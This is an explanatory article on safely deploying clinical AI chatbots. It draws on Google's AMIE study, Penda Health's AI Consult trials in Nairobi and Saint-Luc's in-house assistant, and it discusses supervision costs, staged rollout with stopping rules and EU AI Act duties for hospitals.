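One of seven physicians watched each chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if the patient asked to stop, if the chat caused serious distress, or if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone or a potential for clinical harm. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The team paused after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts, and found no reason to change the protocol.

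Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 98 went to their appointment, and the researchers analysed those 98. No chat had to be stopped for safety reasons. The supervisors flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* says that in those five cases supervisors added missing clinical information. The preprint mentions only three remarks by supervisors, so the Lancet version seems to count them differently. One of the three was about AMIE describing a past operation as if it were still to come.

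By the rule of three, no stops in 98 chats is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. That limit assumes the system stayed the same, but after 50 chats the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. If the two models differ in safety, each has to be assessed on its own 50 or so chats, which raises the limit for each to about 6%.

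The limit also applies only to fairly straightforward patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies, mental health complaints and people without a computer. Even so, two of the 114 people who started the chat turned out to have a pregnancy or mental health concern that differed from the reason they had given the clinic. Such patients would regularly use a chatbot open to everyone.

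Smaller problems were more common than stops. If the hallucination and the five clarifications came from six different chats, supervisors stepped in during about 6% of chats, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Another problem became known only later, when a doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. Doctors returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, so there may have been similar cases.

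AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. These figures may be slightly too high, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, and some of the doctors who made it had read AMIE's list beforehand. In Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that without a control group the study can't show whether AMIE improves on normal care.

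### What supervision would cost

Live supervision suits a study of 100 people but would be very expensive in routine use. If we assume that watching a chat and talking to the patient afterwards takes 30 minutes, covering all 1,452 urgent visits booked at the clinic during the study would have taken 726 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $109,000, or $75 a chat. A physician could probably see the patient in the same half hour.

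The cost per problem prevented is higher still. If one chat in 1,000 needs stopping, a clinic pays $75,000 for 500 hours of supervision per chat stopped. Supervision may be worth paying for during the first few hundred chats, because nobody yet knows whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 40.

Other arrangements take less of physicians' time. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. One physician can then cover several conversations, but a patient may act on bad advice before the rating arrives. In simulations, Google has also limited AMIE to taking the patient's history and sending its suggestions to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient. The physician does not need to watch live, because no unchecked diagnosis reaches the patient.

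### How Penda got clinicians to act on warnings

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work.

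In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get comments. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished part of a patient's record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the warning but may leave the decision unchanged.

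Much of the work concerned timing. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. In another early design, acknowledging one red warning could trigger the next check too soon, causing a string of pop-ups. Testing also produced too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those warnings.

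Other problems appeared only in live use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses slowed so much that advice came too late. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting with clinicians at every clinic, and engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A better model could not have fixed that, so Penda coached them to write notes during the visit.

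Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in January 2025. For the others it ran in shadow mode, logging warnings without showing them to anyone. This let Penda compare the two groups' "left in red" rates, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who didn't.

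Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound, so it worked on how clinicians used them. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and Penda showed every clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The comparison surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate then fell substantially. Clinicians also began to avoid triggering red warnings in the first place, and the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

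The left-in-red rate is a useful measure of whether clinicians respond to warnings, but zero would be a bad target. Some warnings are wrong, and clinicians trying to lower the rate can follow them anyway or reword their notes until the warnings disappear.

### Fewer errors on paper, but little change for patients

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits by its own headline count, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The study gives relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, from which the approximate error rates follow:

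| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

These improvements are worthwhile, though nearly half of visits still had a treatment error. The raters saw only the notes, so some of the gain may come from better note-taking. Errors in history-taking fell the most, but the raters could not distinguish a question the clinician never asked from one that went unrecorded. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

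In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

A randomised trial at Penda then examined patients' outcomes more rigorously. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse which group the result favoured because the groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic, for example,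 supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

As in the earlier study, experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. Patients' outcomes didn't clearly improve, for several possible reasons. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Some control clinicians had probably used the earlier version and may have kept good habits from it. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, although Penda's experience suggests that clinicians need encouragement.

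Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. So the freedom to overrule the model protects patients from some bad advice, but it also lets clinicians disregard a lot of good advice.

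In the trial, reviewers attributed no harm to the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were admitted to hospital or died. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Detecting a modest effect on such events could take more than 100,000 patients, so no clinic can expect to find out before launch whether the tool causes them.

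### Why fewer complaints didn't mean fewer errors in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into its Epic record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the assistant spread. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, on the hospital's own server and can search patients' records, hospital procedures and medical literature.

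The hospital first had 28 senior physicians from nine specialties use the assistant for a month. For most of that time, the assistant could search only the hospital's clinical documents, so that the doctors could get used to it. They had 482 conversations with it and found faults that a test on tidy records might have missed. For example, the assistant couldn't retrieve pathology reports because the hospital's system had not indexed them properly.

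The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise records and write notes. Users could rate any answer, but they rarely did so:

| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers users could rate | 815 | about 20,225 |
| Positive ratings | 25 (3.1%) | 90 (0.4%) |
| Negative ratings | 22 (2.7%) | 100 (0.5%) |

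The second column assumes one answer to each message. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers to 0.5%, but positive ratings fell even more. It is more likely that people had stopped rating answers than that the assistant had improved, because the pilot's volunteers were keen and later users were busy.

The number of complaints depends on how many errors occur and what share of them users notice and report. If the error rate doubles while users become one-fifth as likely to report an error, complaints fall by 60%. A lack of complaints therefore can't show that a chatbot has no faults, although complaints can reveal faults when users do report them.

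Even the positive ratings were unreliable. One doctor rated an answer positively but commented that it described an eye operation wrongly. Another gave a positive rating to an answer with unsuitable advice about osteoporosis. In the pilot's only reported hallucination, the assistant said that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not in the record.

Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of conversations and using other models to look for unsafe answers. The sample should be random, so that it includes answers nobody complained about. Checking 200 answers at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours a month.

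### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Reviewers could find more problems per hour if they knew where to look. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where problems would occur with an assistant built into the record system of an academic medical centre. Users rated only 1.6% of 74,729 interactions with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 878 ratings remained after the researchers removed follow-up questions and incomplete data.

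Their program estimates the risk of a thumbs down before the assistant writes its answer. It uses the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two models will reply. The researchers tested it on 19 later weeks of ratings and retrained it each week. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, it would rank the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the question, it would do so about 62% of the time.

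A hospital has to choose how readily the program raises an alarm. The test weeks had 427 rated answers, of which users rejected 168:

| Setting | Answers flagged | Rejections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 | 125 |
| Broad | 415 | 167 | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to withhold answers and the broad one to add warnings or extra checks. The strict setting is usually right when it flags an answer, but it misses 87% of rejections. The broad setting catches nearly all of them but flags 97% of all answers, so it is hardly better than checking every answer.

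False alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use, because people may be more likely to rate an answer that annoys them. If users would reject 10% of all answers, rather than the 39% in the test, the middle setting would flag about 516 of every 1,000 answers, and users would reject only 82 of those.

A rejected answer is also not necessarily wrong. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians may have wanted more detail, or the nurse practitioners may have missed errors. If the nurse practitioners missed errors, the program would learn to rate nurse practitioners' questions as low-risk and send reviewers elsewhere. A hospital can use the program to choose some conversations for review, but it still needs the random sample to find errors that users accept.

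Automatic monitoring can also compare answers with the patient's record and repeat a fixed set of questions each night to detect sudden changes in the chatbot's answers. These checks cover far more answers than people can read, but they also make errors, so staff need to check a sample of the answers they pass as well as the ones they flag.

### Four stages and when to stop

Taken together, the three cases suggest a sequence that a hospital could follow. The stopping rules here are examples, and a hospital should set its own according to the harm an error could do:

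| Stage | Who sees the output | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Reviewers only | Don't go further until 300 random cases in a row produce no dangerous output |
| Supervised use | Users, with a clinician checking every output | Pause after the first safety stop and find the cause |
| Limited release | Volunteers or a few wards | Withdraw the tool at the seventh unsafe answer in a random sample of 300 |
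| Wider release | More departments, a few at a time | Investigate a department if 4 of its 100 sampled answers in a month are unsafe |

Silent running shows how the model handles real records and how fast it responds, without affecting care. It can't show how people will react to the model's warnings, and Penda found that clinicians ignored sound ones. It also raises an ethical problem, because the model may flag a dangerous dose when nobody is reading its output. Before starting, the hospital should decide whether a reviewer will read the most serious warnings in time to act on them.

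In supervised use, a hospital needs rules for when to pause the whole launch as well as when to interrupt a single conversation. The AMIE study had four criteria for when a physician should interrupt a chat, and a scheduled pause after ten patients so the team could reconsider the study. A hospital also has to decide who can switch the tool off and how staff will work without it.

For the limited release, the threshold of seven unsafe answers in a sample of 300 assumes that the hospital will accept a rate of 1%, or about three in the sample. At that rate, seven or more would turn up by chance only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, the rule would stop the release about 80% of the time. The hospital can stop as soon as the seventh appears, without reviewing the rest of the sample.

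Repeated checks produce more false alarms. With 20 departments and monthly samples, a hospital makes 240 checks a year. Even if every department had an acceptable rate of 1%, chance alone would trigger the rule for wider release four or five times a year. Triggering the rule is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for an automatic shutdown. A single death or serious injury that the tool may have caused should still lead to an immediate pause.

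A new model needs to repeat the earlier stages, though perhaps more quickly. Saint-Luc first tests a new model on exam questions and its own standard tasks, then gives it to a group of experienced physicians for a fixed period. The hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release the model to everyone or reject it.

Launching slowly can also harm patients. Penda's 2025 study estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year. If that is right, each month of delay would mean about 2,400 visits with errors that the tool could have prevented. A long supervised stage is therefore easier to justify for a chatbot that talks to patients than for one that gives a second opinion on a clinician's decision.

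### What the EU AI Act requires of hospitals

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in steps. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess. Under the text passed in 2024, a hospital that uses such a system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and give trained staff the job of overseeing the system;
- monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
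- suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk.

That text set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for its rules on AI in medical devices. It put AI that triages emergency patients on a separate high-risk list, with a starting date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as August 2028 and the second to as late as December 2027, so hospitals should check the version now in force. The 2024 text also set two duties that apply whether or not a system is labelled high-risk. It required organisations, from February 2025, to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. It also required suppliers, from August 2026, to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, which would matter for a tool like AMIE.

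A chatbot that only helps staff draft routine letters will usually not be a medical device, so the AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to it. Saint-Luc, however, registered its assistant with the Belgian authorities as an in-house medical device, in the second-lowest of four risk classes. Devices in that class normally need an outside assessment, but those a hospital makes for its own use do not, so it is less clear whether they count as high-risk under the AI Act. If they do, Saint-Luc also has a supplier's duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

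Saint-Luc chose to prepare for the high-risk requirements anyway. It documents the assistant's purpose and limits, records every model version, trains users and has a policy for monitoring after launch.
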